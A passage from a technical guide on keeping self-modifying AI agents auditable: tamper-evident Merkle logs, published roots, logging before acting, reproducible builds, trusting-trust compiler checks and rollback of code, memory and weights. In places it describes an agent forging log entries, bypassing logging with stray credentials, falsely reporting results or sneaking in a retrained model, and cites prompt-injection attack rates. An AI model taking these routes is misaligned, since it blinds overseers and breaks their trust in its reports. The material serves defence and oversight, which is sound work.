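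To prove that v3's original entry is in the log, the log's keeper sends the entry with L2, N01 and N4567. The auditor computes L3 from the entry, then uses the three formulas to compute R. If R matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is the original one. The proof takes three hashes, or 96 bytes, and the auditor does not have to see any other entry.

A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so doubling the log adds one hash. For a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 entries.

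The tree also supports a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown. An auditor who checked this log after its first four entries would have recorded N0123 as the root. At eight entries, the keeper sends N4567, and the auditor checks that hashing N0123 and N4567 together produces R. If it does, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. An outsider can therefore test the rule that an old log must be a prefix of the new one, which Exo's storage contract states for its own history. Proofs for other log sizes need more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

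### Why someone else has to hold the root

Nothing in the tree is secret, so whoever controls the whole log can recompute it. An operator who changes v3's score can calculate new values for L3, N23, N0123 and R, and every internal check will then pass. The auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the root from before the edit. *aiAuthZ* states this limit for its chain. Zhang says PunkGo's guarantees do not cover an attacker with full control of the computer, because that person could stop the program and rebuild the tree.

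Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute a consistent alternative history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

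The pattern is more informative than the percentages. The chain scored 90% because one of the ten positions was the log's last entry, so more positions would have raised its score. The last row matters most because a competent person hiding a change would produce a consistent history, and only roots published outside the log exposed such a change.

Forward-secure logging offers some protection without an outside copy of every root. NovaFabric credits Schneier and Kelsey with applying it to logs on untrusted machines. In a simple version, the logger starts with a secret key k(0) and gives a copy to a trusted party. It attaches a tag to each entry, computed from the entry and the current key, then replaces the key and erases the old one:

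tag(i) = MAC(k(i), e(i))

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

A MAC is a code that only someone with the key can compute. Suppose the self-modifying system takes over the logging machine just after the entry for v5. It finds k(6) but cannot work backwards to k(5) or earlier keys, so it can't compute a valid MAC for an altered v3 entry. It can still write false entries for v6 and v7, or cut the log short. The method suits operators who worry about the system or an intruder, but it doesn't protect outsiders from an operator who kept k(0) and can therefore compute every later key.

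For those outsiders, an independent witness is better. It keeps the latest root and signs a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. The operator then can't quietly replace history, and can't show a regulator one version and a customer another unless the witness signs both. The witness handles only hashes, so it doesn't need to see the prompts or code. Certificate Transparency applies the same kind of public checking to website certificates. The IETF specification says that these logs let the people affected detect a wrongly issued certificate, but don't prevent it from being issued.

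Someone has to audit the log for later changes to show. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach define a tamper-evident log by its audits, in which the logger must prove to auditors that entries are still present and that the log agrees with what they saw before. If an operator sends roots to a witness that never requests a proof, the operator has little more than a backup of the roots.

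### Public anchoring and what it costs

Anchoring means publishing roots somewhere that neither side of a dispute can alter. Flight Recorder groups events into epochs, builds a Merkle tree with root M(t) for each, and links the epochs:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

It publishes R(t) on a blockchain, so a missing epoch breaks the link to the next one. The published data reveals nothing about the events themselves.

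Longer epochs are cheaper but leave more of the recent entries without a published root, and an intruder can change those. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation for 100 transactions on a test network and projected prices for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second and ether at $2,500. A layer-2 network processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the main chain, and settles them there.

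| Events per epoch | Exposed period | Layer-2 cost | Ethereum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

A lineage log has far fewer entries than an action log. At the same prices, publishing a root after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 candidates would have added about $0.18 on layer 2, or $550 on Ethereum, to a run that cost about $22,000.

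Local recording also adds little overhead. The full Flight Recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. PunkGo took a median of about 1.3 milliseconds for actions that change something and handled roughly 400 actions per second. The two delays were measured on different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to tell which design is faster, but both are tiny compared with a model call. PunkGo has a scaling problem because it reloads every stored hash to build a proof. That took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 because filling the log took too long. Merkle trees don't require this reloading, so the fault is in the implementation.

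Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest a transparency log or a time-stamping service for two parties with an agreed auditor. They did not test these alternatives, but the advice is sensible. Most operators of self-modifying systems can start by sending each root to write-once storage under an account that neither the system nor its daily administrators can use. They can add an external witness if people outside the company need to trust the record.

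A published root shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that it was written when the event happened. An operator could run a candidate on Monday, decide on Thursday how to describe it, and publish the root on Friday. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that operators may delay anchoring on purpose, and that detecting this requires someone to monitor whether roots are published on schedule.

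### Recording before acting

Most logs record an action after it happens. If the program crashes in between, the action has taken effect and the log has no trace of it. Databases avoid this by describing a change in a log before making it. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, apply the same principle to agents. Their design divides each action among separate programs:

1. The driver asks the language model for the next action and writes it to the log as an intention.
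2. One or more voters read the intention and write their votes.
3. The decider counts the votes and writes either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor carries out the action only after reading a commit, and then writes the result.

Each program may write only certain types of entry. The executor runs code from the model, so it can write results but not votes or commits. Balakrishnan and colleagues also require the executor to run separately from the voters and decider, because if it could modify them, it could approve anything.

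After a crash, a commit without a result shows which action is in doubt. The action may have happened fully, partly or not at all, so someone has to inspect the environment before repeating it. In one test, Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped a slow agent partway through computing checksums for 2,000 folders, and a recovery agent took over. It read the logged intentions, checked the output file and found that 1,184 folders were finished. It then replaced the slow code and completed the other 816 without repeating any of the finished ones.

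Writing first lets the voters block an action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, an older model with no defence carried out the attacker's task in 48.2% of attack cases. A voter with fixed rules reduced this to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised task completion to 78.4%. Average time per task rose from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds. These results are probably optimistic, because another model wrote the rules after analysing the older model's runs on the benchmark.

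In PunkGo's ordinary process, the agent runs a command itself and then submits a report with hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether the hashes refer to real files. This process is easier to add to an existing agent, but if the agent doesn't report an action, the record has no entry for it.

For a self-modifying system, activations and external effects are the most important actions to log before they happen. The fixed supervisor that starts new versions can refuse to start one unless the log already contains its entry and the gate's approval. The operator can log less important actions, such as reading a file in the scratch directory, after they happen.

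A prior record is useful only if it is specific enough. In LogAct an intention can be a whole program, and a line that runs a build script may lead to hundreds of actions that the entry does not list. The rule also covers only actions that go through the executor. If the agent's code holds a credential that works elsewhere, it can act without logging an intention. This is the problem of complete mediation, which also limits Exo's proof.

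### Integrity, completeness and truth

A matching root shows integrity, meaning that nobody changed the covered entries after the root was recorded. It does not show that the log is complete, with an entry for every relevant event, or that the entries are accurate. If a model writes a false transcript and the logger hashes it, the proof will show only that the transcript is unaltered.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee a complete record. Their recorder numbers the events it receives, so an event that bypasses it leaves no gap in the numbering. For future work, they suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can sign a statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator had not switched off the recording, though a stolen signing key would defeat this check.

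Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but it applies only to actions that agents submit and that fall within their permissions and budgets. In Zhang's test, 15 permitted actions produced entries and five forbidden ones produced none, as that definition requires.

The accuracy of a record depends on who supplies the information. K-Dense BYOK uses a separate recorder to observe what runs, an approach that its developers trace to older tools that watch which files a program opens. This is better evidence than the agent's own account, though it is limited to what the recorder can see. LogAct's results come from the executor, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that an executor that modifies itself could report false results from then on. The log would still contain only approved intentions, but the environment would no longer match them. They say that comparing the two could in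 principle reveal this. An operator can mark each field as measured by the host or reported by the system, so that an auditor knows which ones to verify.

In the eight-version example, the old root reveals a change to v3's score from 0.58 to 0.68. It does not show whether 0.58 was the right score, or whether the operator tested v3 five times and entered only the best result. To reveal discarded tests, the host can write an entry before it creates each test sandbox and refuse to create a sandbox without one. Four discarded tests would then leave four entries without results, which the operator would have to explain.

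## Checking that the running program matches the recorded source

A lineage log can prove that nobody has altered the recorded source of v3 since the operator logged it, but the machine may be running something else. The build may have used a different library, a supervisor process may have restarted an older file, or someone may have edited the live copy to fix an urgent fault. An auditor who read only the recorded source would then be reviewing a different program from the one running.

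### From source to running program

A compiler turns source code into an executable, a file that the computer can run. The executable depends on the source, the compiler's version and settings, and every library it includes. When the program starts, it also reads configuration files, prompts and, for a local model, weights. An operator has to identify all of these to know what was running.

Many harnesses are Python programs, which an interpreter runs from source. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a dissertation on checking compilers, Wheeler (2009) notes that malicious code then has no separate executable to hide in, although the interpreter is itself usually compiled. Python weakens this advantage by saving compiled copies of the modules it imports. By default, it checks a saved copy against the source file's modification time and size, but not its contents.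 The operator can avoid running a mismatched copy by starting every version without saved copies.

Five checks cover different parts of the path from source to running program:

| Check | What it establishes | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned inputs | Which source, libraries and tools the build should use | The build program, to use only those |
| Reproducible build | That the executable follows from the recorded inputs | The people who rebuild it, and the compiler |
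| Signed provenance | Which platform built the executable, and from what | The build platform and whoever holds its signing key |
| Hash comparison at activation | That the file about to start is the approved one | The supervisor and the operating system |
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine loaded | The chip's manufacturer and the source of the expected hashes |

### Pinned inputs and reproducible builds

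A build script can fetch inputs that aren't on the operator's list, even when the operator has pinned everything on it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for build security, therefore distinguishes pinned builds from hermetic ones, which use only the listed inputs. Turning off the network during the build removes the most obvious source of extra inputs.

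A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the goal as

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

If two machines build different files from the same source, someone may have interfered with one of the builds, but the difference can also have many harmless causes. *Lila* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring reproducibility, lists build times embedded in the file, compilers whose output varies, and differences between file systems.

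Dietrich and colleagues used two automatic tools to rebuild 10,449 popular releases of Python packages. The first tool produced a package for 68.0% of the releases and the second for 56.5%, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt packages, respectively, were identical to the published ones. The researchers had already excluded packages with compiled components, which are harder cases. The first tool failed on 3,343 releases. In 1,400 of these failures, it could not identify the package's source repository, and in another 633, something the build needed was unavailable.

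An operator should be able to do much better than these tools, which had to work out how somebody else had built each package. The operator controls the original build and can record its inputs at the time. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) concludes that it does. Functional package managers treat each build as a function of inputs the developer has declared, so they already collect most of the necessary information.

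When exact reproduction fails, a looser comparison may help. Dietrich and colleagues' tool, daleq4py, applies fixed rules to the rebuilt and published packages to remove harmless differences, then compares what remains. Among rebuilds from matching source, it found 60.2% and 78.9% equivalent to the published package. But a difference is harmless only if it doesn't affect what the program does. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* says that this kind of comparison assumes the original source was benign and reasonably written. That assumption is weak when a self-modifying system wrote the source and nobody has reviewed it, so the system's operator should insist on identical files.

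*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility brings users no security until independent verifiers rebuild the software and other tools act on the results. For a self-modifying system, the gate could hold any candidate for which two builders produce different files. According to SLSA, the builders must be truly independent, since a flaw in software they share could let an attacker compromise both. Another gap is that not all of the verifiers' own software is reproducible yet, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025).

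### Signed provenance

An auditor can use provenance to learn where an executable came from without rebuilding it. A candidate's provenance would contain the executable's hash, the source commit, the build process and the identity of the build platform. in-toto is a general framework for signed statements about the steps of software production. SLSA recommends the in-toto format and specifies what the statements must contain.

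SLSA version 1.2 has three build levels above zero. At level 1, provenance exists but may be unsigned. It can reveal mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit, but anyone can forge it. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, so a verifier can detect changes made after the build. At level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps.

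A self-modifying system needs level 3 because its candidates can contain build steps that the system wrote. If those steps could reach the signing key, they could sign a false statement about their own build. The same requirements apply to any machine that contributes information to the provenance, so the platform should observe the build directly and not accept details from the agent's sandbox.

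A program with valid provenance can still be unsafe. SLSA does not address producers who deliberately write malicious software, and a package's level does not cover its dependencies, which the provenance may not fully list. SLSA 1.2 also doesn't require reproducible builds, although *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* says that SLSA's highest level does. An early draft of SLSA included them in a fourth level, but the current version treats independent rebuilding as one way to meet the requirements.

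SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and it traces provenance no further back. Code that an agent wrote and an automatic gate accepted does not meet this definition, so the operator has to continue the trace through the lineage log to the version of the agent that wrote the code and the evidence on which the gate accepted it.

### Comparing hashes at activation

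The supervisor makes the next check just before it starts a new version. It computes a hash of everything the version will use and compares it with the approved hash in the log. One way to cover all the parts is to hash each one and then hash the results together:

r = H(h(program) ‖ h(libraries) ‖ h(configuration) ‖ h(prompts) ‖ h(weights))

If r differs from the approved value, the supervisor refuses to start the version, and the separate hashes show which part changed. If only h(prompts) differs, for example, a reviewer can start with the prompts. Files that change in normal use, such as memory, need their own snapshots, because including them in r would make every restart fail.

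The supervisor has to start the same copy of the program that it checked. If the system can write to the file between the check and the start, the check proves little. The supervisor can prevent this by copying the approved files to storage that the system cannot write to, checking that copy and starting the program from there.

The comparison also depends on the operating system. Wheeler warns that a compromised system could show an inspector one file and run another. He suggests shutting the machine down and reading its storage directly, or including more of the system in the check. When the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can shut it down and read its storage from the host, without relying on software inside it.

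A check at start-up does not cover code that the program loads later. Exo replaces its policy in the middle of a task, so each new policy must be compared with the recorded source. The same applies to each new tool that a harness writes and loads without a restart. Otherwise, the log may contain the correct hash for the version that ran at start-up while the program is now running different code.

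### Remote attestation

An outside auditor who doesn't want to rely on the operator's supervisor can use remote attestation to get evidence from the machine's hardware. In a common design, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, and a security chip stores the results. The auditor sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the stored hashes and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signed response.

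The measurements must cover the harness as well as the Python interpreter, because the interpreter's hash is the same whatever harness it runs. The auditor also needs the expected hashes, which must come from a reproducible build or trustworthy provenance. Without them, the attestation proves only that the machine loaded some unknown file.

Attestation can miss changes made to a program in memory after it loads, and it relies on the chip's manufacturer. It is probably unnecessary for a researcher who controls the whole machine. It makes more sense when a customer or regulator has to check a system that somebody else operates.

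### Thompson's problem with compilers

All five checks can succeed even when the program does something that no source file contains. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can add hidden behaviour to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, so the behaviour can survive even when the compiler's source is clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can show that a program built by an untrusted compiler is safe.

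Reproducing the build doesn't help if both builders use the same compromised compiler, because they will get the same compromised file. The provenance will correctly name the compiler, and the hashes will match.

Mismatches between a program and its source are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Wheeler cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that a counterfeit version of Apple's development software, which came to light in 2015, added malicious code to over 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. Reading the apps' source would not have revealed the added code, although the case did not involve a compiler that corrupted its own successors.

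Most self-modifying systems use a fixed compiler from an outside supplier. If the system cannot alter the compiler, self-modification adds nothing to the risk that every user of that compiler takes. The language model is not a compiler in this sense either, because it writes source code that a reviewer can read.

The risk grows when the system builds or edits its own build tools. Suppose version 4 introduces a fault into the build tool and version 5 removes it from the source. If the operator uses version 4's tool to build version 5's, the new tool may still contain the fault even though version 5's source does not. Wheeler describes a deliberate form of this problem and warns that comparing only the first and last versions of the source will miss it. An auditor therefore has to read every change to the build tools, including those later reversed.

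The simplest precaution is to build every version, including its build tools, with a fixed compiler from the protected layer, so that no version's tools build the next version. An operator who can't do this needs a way to test the compiler.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation develops a test that Henry Spencer first suggested in 1998. It uses a second compiler, from a different origin, to check whether a compiler's executable matches its source. In the largest demonstration, Wheeler tested the C compiler in GCC, a widely used free collection of compilers, against Intel's icc:

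1. Wheeler first made the compiler to be tested. The GCC supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, compiled the source of GCC 3.0.4, and the resulting compiler then compiled the same source again. The second result is A.
2. Intel's icc 11.0 compiled the source of GCC 3.0.4. The result is stage 1.
3. Stage 1 compiled the same source. The result is stage 2.
4. Wheeler compared stage 2 with A, bit for bit. They were identical.

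If s is the source of GCC 3.0.4 and c(s, k) is the result when compiler k compiles it, the two series of builds are

A = c(s, c(s, Fedora's GCC))

stage 2 = c(s, c(s, icc))

The inner results differ because icc and Fedora's GCC produce different machine code. But both results are working copies of GCC 3.0.4, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Similarly, a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 should print 4 whichever compiler translated it, even if the instructions differ. If Fedora's GCC had passed hidden behaviour on to A, stage 2 would lack it, unless icc had introduced the same behaviour.

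If the compiler under test was built by a parent compiler with different source, the trusted compiler first compiles the parent's source. The resulting compiler then compiles the source of the compiler under test.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

If the test's assumptions hold, a match shows that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source. The trusted compiler must translate the parent's source correctly and contain nothing that would affect this test, though it can be slow or have unrelated faults. The parent compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. The operator must also trust the machines and the comparison program, and be sure that the executable under test is the one in use.

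A match does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to review it. The match also covers only the parts that the operator tested. Wheeler left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the GCC test, so the result does not apply to them.

A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Wheeler's GCC comparison failed at first, partly because the build had embedded the name of the working directory in the executable. GCC's build process had also reused an old library because the file dates suggested that it was current, so the executable mixed the output of two compilers. Finding this out took a long time, and the files matched only after Wheeler changed the build process.

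An earlier test of tcc, a small C compiler, also failed because of ordinary faults. For example, tcc stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so their values depended on the environment. But when Wheeler tested a Lisp compiler that a researcher had deliberately corrupted, the mismatch was evidence of tampering, and the differences showed that the compiler treated a login program specially.

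Wheeler knows of one use of the test on a real distributed compiler, GNU Mes, which helps build a complete operating system from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical results every time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components.

If a self-modifying system edits its own compiler, the fixed outside compiler can serve as the trusted one. The gate then has to reject any edit that the outside compiler cannot build, or the test will become impossible. For example, Wheeler chose the old GCC 3.0.4 partly because icc could not easily compile several newer versions.

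### Why weights are harder to check

A hash can identify a model's weights as exactly as it identifies a program. An operator can use it to confirm that the server has loaded the approved file, but usually can't rebuild that file to check where it came from.

Training often can't be repeated exactly, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training performs many additions on many processors at once, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow. An operator can sometimes force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and a different processor or software library may still change the result.

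The operator can record the starting weights, the training data and code, the random seeds and the hardware, and save the weights at regular intervals. An auditor can then repeat the training between two saved points and check whether the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. But a tolerance wide enough for rounding differences might also hide a small deliberate change.

Direct edits to weights, like those in the experiment by Fan, Liu and their co-authors, are easier to check. The operator can save the difference between the old and new weights, and an auditor can add it to the old weights and compare the result with the new ones. A match proves what changed, but not how the system arrived at the change or what the change does.

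Diverse double-compiling doesn't work when one model helps train the next, for example by writing its training examples. The method relies on correct compilers producing programs that behave the same way, but two good models can write completely different examples. If an auditor replaced the first model with a trusted one and got different weights, they couldn't tell from the difference whether anyone had tampered with the original.

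In Irregular's test, comparing hashes before the server loaded the retrained model would have revealed the replacement, but discovering that the new model could reproduce private values from its training data required testing the model itself.

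## Rolling back code, data and environment

When a test or a hash comparison shows that the wrong version is running, operators usually restore an earlier one. That version consisted of code, stored data such as memory, the files and processes in its sandbox, and a model with particular weights. Restoring only one of these may create a combination that has never run before.

### What an operator can restore

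Code is usually the easiest part to roll back. In Exo, rolling back the policy means picking an earlier version of the code and activating it through the guardian, like any other candidate. Krentsel and colleagues restore stored data from saved earlier values and the sandbox from snapshots. Rollback keeps the execution history, including the record of the failed version.

Exo never changes its model's weights. A system that changes them needs saved copies to roll back, and at two bytes per weight, each copy of a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. If another company hosts the model, the operator can return to an old version only while that company still offers it.

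| Part | How the operator restores it | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Active code | Reactivates an earlier version through the gate | Memory, and files the faulty version wrote |
| Stored data | Returns to earlier saved values | The code, and any newer data it holds in working memory |
| Sandbox | Loads a snapshot of files, and sometimes of processes | Anything stored outside the sandbox |
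| Weights | Reloads a saved file | The harness, and notes the newer model wrote |

*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. The Infinity Machine's kernel keeps a version history with rollback, and Ganesan calls every self-modification "auditable and reversible". But the Infinity Machine's gate rejected the only edit it evaluated, so there has not yet been an accepted edit to reverse.

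### Snapshots and copy-on-write storage

A snapshot preserves the state of something at one moment. The simplest way to make one is to copy every file, which is slow for a large folder. Copy-on-write storage is faster because the snapshot and the current version share all the data that has not changed.

Suppose a sandbox's files sit in a stack of layers, where a program sees the topmost copy of each file. The bottom layer is read-only and holds the original harness.py, and an empty writable layer lies on top. When the agent edits harness.py, the system copies the file into the upper layer and changes the copy. To take a snapshot, the system makes that layer read-only and adds a new empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the older stack. The original harness.py becomes visible again, and the edited copy remains in its own layer as evidence.

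*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that switches layers while the agent's files are open and also saves running processes. At each snapshot, the agent's process makes a frozen duplicate of itself, which shares all its memory with the original until one of them changes something. The system also writes a slower copy to disk in case it later discards the duplicate. This saves a lot of work because an average step in the paper's tests changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

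DeltaBox took a mean of 1.86 milliseconds to restore a snapshot from a frozen duplicate and 9.29 from disk. Copying the files and repeating every earlier command took 14.2 seconds. The last two rows of this table are measurements from the same test, and the others are typical ranges that Dong and colleagues give:

| Method | Files | Running processes | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 0.1–1 s |
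| Copy of the whole folder | Yes | No | 0.1–10 s |
| Docker image, then restart | Yes | No | 1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | Yes | No | 0.01–1 s |
| Firecracker memory snapshot | No | Yes | 0.12–0.7 s |
| E2B, a virtual machine sandbox | Yes | Yes | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.002 s |

Dong and colleagues need this speed for search, where an agent tries one approach, backs up and tries another dozens of times per task. An operator who retires a faulty version once a month can easily wait 14 seconds, and for that operator what the snapshot leaves out matters more than speed.

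### What snapshots leave out

If an operator restores files but leaves the process running, the two no longer match. Python, for example, loads a module into memory when a program first imports it, so an operator can put the old harness.py back on disk while the agent keeps running the faulty one. If the operator restores only the process, it works with files that have changed since its state was saved. DeltaBox therefore saves and restores the files and the process together.

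When a version is faulty, restoring the files and starting a new process is usually safer than restoring a saved process, which may already hold bad data. Saved processes are more useful as evidence, or for resuming a long task from a point known to be sound.

Krentsel and colleagues warn that Docker image snapshots omit process memory and any source code mounted from the host. The second omission is easy to overlook in a self-modifying system, because the agent edits its own source through a mount. If that mount comes from the host, a snapshot of the container saves the agent's scratch files but not the code it was rewriting, so the operator has to save the source separately.

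DeltaBox restores only a task's project folder and the agent's processes. It does not restore the guest kernel, the program that handles network connections, or files elsewhere in the virtual machine. Two of its features also suit search better than recovery. It can delete snapshots that the search will not revisit, and those may include the one an investigator wants. It also runs each restore through a program inside the virtual machine, so a version that took over the machine could interfere with the restore. An operator should keep some snapshots that the host takes and restores by itself, even though they are slower.

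None of these snapshots cover databases, web applications or cloud services, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes. Each needs its own backup, ideally taken at the same time as the others.

### Rolling back automatically

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command as a transaction that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. The sandbox uses a fixed list to identify harmless commands, such as listing a folder, which it runs directly, and destructive ones, which it blocks. For all other commands, it copies the project folder, runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. If the code indicates failure, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

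In Yan's tests, the sandbox restored the folder after all 20 induced failures and blocked all 20 destructive commands. These came from a suite of ten scenarios, so they show only that the mechanism works on the cases it was built for. Yan puts the overhead at 14.5%, but the paper's timings don't support this. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, which is about 39% longer. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds went on copying a 250-megabyte folder, which copy-on-write storage would largely avoid.

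Relying on the exit code is a greater weakness. A faulty edit to a harness normally finishes without an error, because the write itself succeeds. Yan's sandbox would then delete the only copy of the earlier state. This kind of rollback cleans up after crashes and half-finished installations, but faults discovered days later require snapshots that are kept after the command finishes.

Another approach is to have the model write an undo procedure for each edit. *EvoUndo* tested this on 600 self-modification tasks in a simulated harness. The model produced 478 edits that improved the harness, but for 197 of them, or 41%, its undo procedure failed to restore the earlier state reliably. The tests varied the starting state, so a procedure that worked only from the original state did not pass. Many procedures failed because the undo language had no commands for things such as files or the order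 of components. With a richer language and feedback from a checker, the model repaired 180 of the 197.

Plain snapshots of the affected parts still did better than EvoUndo. In a test of removing one edit while keeping later ones, snapshots succeeded in all 300 cases where the later edits affected other parts of the harness, and EvoUndo in 243. Where later edits affected the same part, snapshots succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. Operators should therefore take snapshots where they can and expect to resolve overlapping edits by hand.

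### Rolling back a faulty version

In the lineage example, the main line is v0–v1–v2–v3–v5–v6 and the branch is v2–v4–v7. Suppose the operator activated v2, v3, v5 and v6 in turn, and tested v4 and v7 without activating them. While v6 is running, the operator discovers that v3 introduced a fault that swaps the day and month in some dates.

1. **Stop the running version from outside.** The operator uses the host to pause v6's virtual machine, cut its network access and suspend its credentials. Asking v6 to shut itself down is unreliable, since it may hang or ignore the request. The operator also has to cancel any jobs that v6 scheduled on other machines.

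2. **Preserve the evidence.** Pausing the machine keeps its working memory, which a shutdown would erase. The operator copies the memory, disk and logs to storage that the system can't reach, and records a hash of each. The copies may contain passwords or private messages, so they need encryption and a limit on who can read them.

3. **Find the last sound version.** A test for the fault passes on v2 and fails on v3. In a longer line, the operator can test the middle version first and then keep halving the range, which takes about seven tests for 80 versions. This works only if the fault persisted once it appeared. Running v2 with v6's memory is also worthwhile. If the fault appears there too, some of it is in the stored data.

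4. **Trace the descendants.** The parent fields show that v5 and v6 descend from v3, so the operator bars all three from activation. A later edit may have removed the fault from v6 by accident, but until a test shows this, v6 counts as affected.

5. **Restore.** The operator loads v2's code into a fresh sandbox, with the libraries, model and memory snapshot that the log lists for it. v4 is newer and also free of the fault, but it has never been in live use.

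6. **Retest.** v2 has to pass the gate again, because its old results may depend on a service or model that has since changed. The operator adds the date test to the gate as well. Otherwise, the system could propose v3's edit again and have it accepted.

7. **Record the rollback, then activate.** The restored version becomes a new entry, v8. The entry names v2 as the source of the code and v6 as the version it replaces, and gives the reason and the approver. The entries for v3, v5 and v6 stay in the log.

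In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the outer program can pick almost any archived version as the next parent. If barred versions stay in the archive, the list of barred versions has to apply to parent selection too, or the search may build on v3 again.

### When memory crosses between branches

The test results for v7 may be wrong even though its code is sound. Its ancestors, v2 and v4, do not contain the fault, but v7 read a note written by v5 that put a deadline on 3 April instead of 4 March. A search of the parent fields would miss this.

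To find such cases, the operator needs a record of which notes, summaries and tools came from which others. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores this record as a graph. After someone reports a bad entry, the system follows the links forward and withdraws everything it reaches. It then builds replacements from the entries that are still valid, tests them and makes only the successful ones available. It withdraws entries first so that an agent can't keep using the bad ones during the repair.

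They also tested six existing memory systems that lack such a step. After a deletion, correction or change of tool, 92.4–99.7% of the later actions in the affected tasks still relied on invalid information. With their own method the figure was zero, but the design guarantees this when the test supplies every link, because the system withdraws everything the links reach. Since one lost link can hide a whole chain of later entries, removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected entries in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

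The system also failed to restore much of the withdrawn material. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online services, it rebuilt 22–45% of the entries it tried to repair, depending on the kind of change. Withdrawing everything can also be too cautious. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) points out that an entry derived from a bad one may still have independent support. If v7 had also read the correct deadline in the original email, its plan might still be valid. Checking for such support avoids rerunning steps unnecessarily.

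*MemTX* (2026) treats entries differently by type, revoking beliefs, quarantining summaries until it can rebuild them, and either marking actions for reversal or recording them as leaked. It logs each repair but can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded.

The simple alternative is to restore the whole memory to its state before v3 ran. This removes every bad note, including those with missing links, but also every good note written since. It is better when the links are incomplete, as they will be in most systems today. The operator can then check individual notes and copy them back.

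Neither method removes information that has entered the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small trained add-on to a language model. After they withdrew the bad entries from memory, the add-on suppressed only 12.5% of what it should have forgotten. Adding a training step to remove the information raised this to 86.4%. Full retraining reached 91.8% but took over eight times as much computation as that step. If the operator has saved the weights from before the bad data arrived, reloading them is simpler and removes all of the information.

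### Restoring a version with a known flaw

Rolling back can also bring back faults that a later version fixed. Suppose v2's download tool runs scripts it finds in email attachments, and v3 fixed this but broke the dates. Going back to v2 restores the flaw, which outsiders may already know about.

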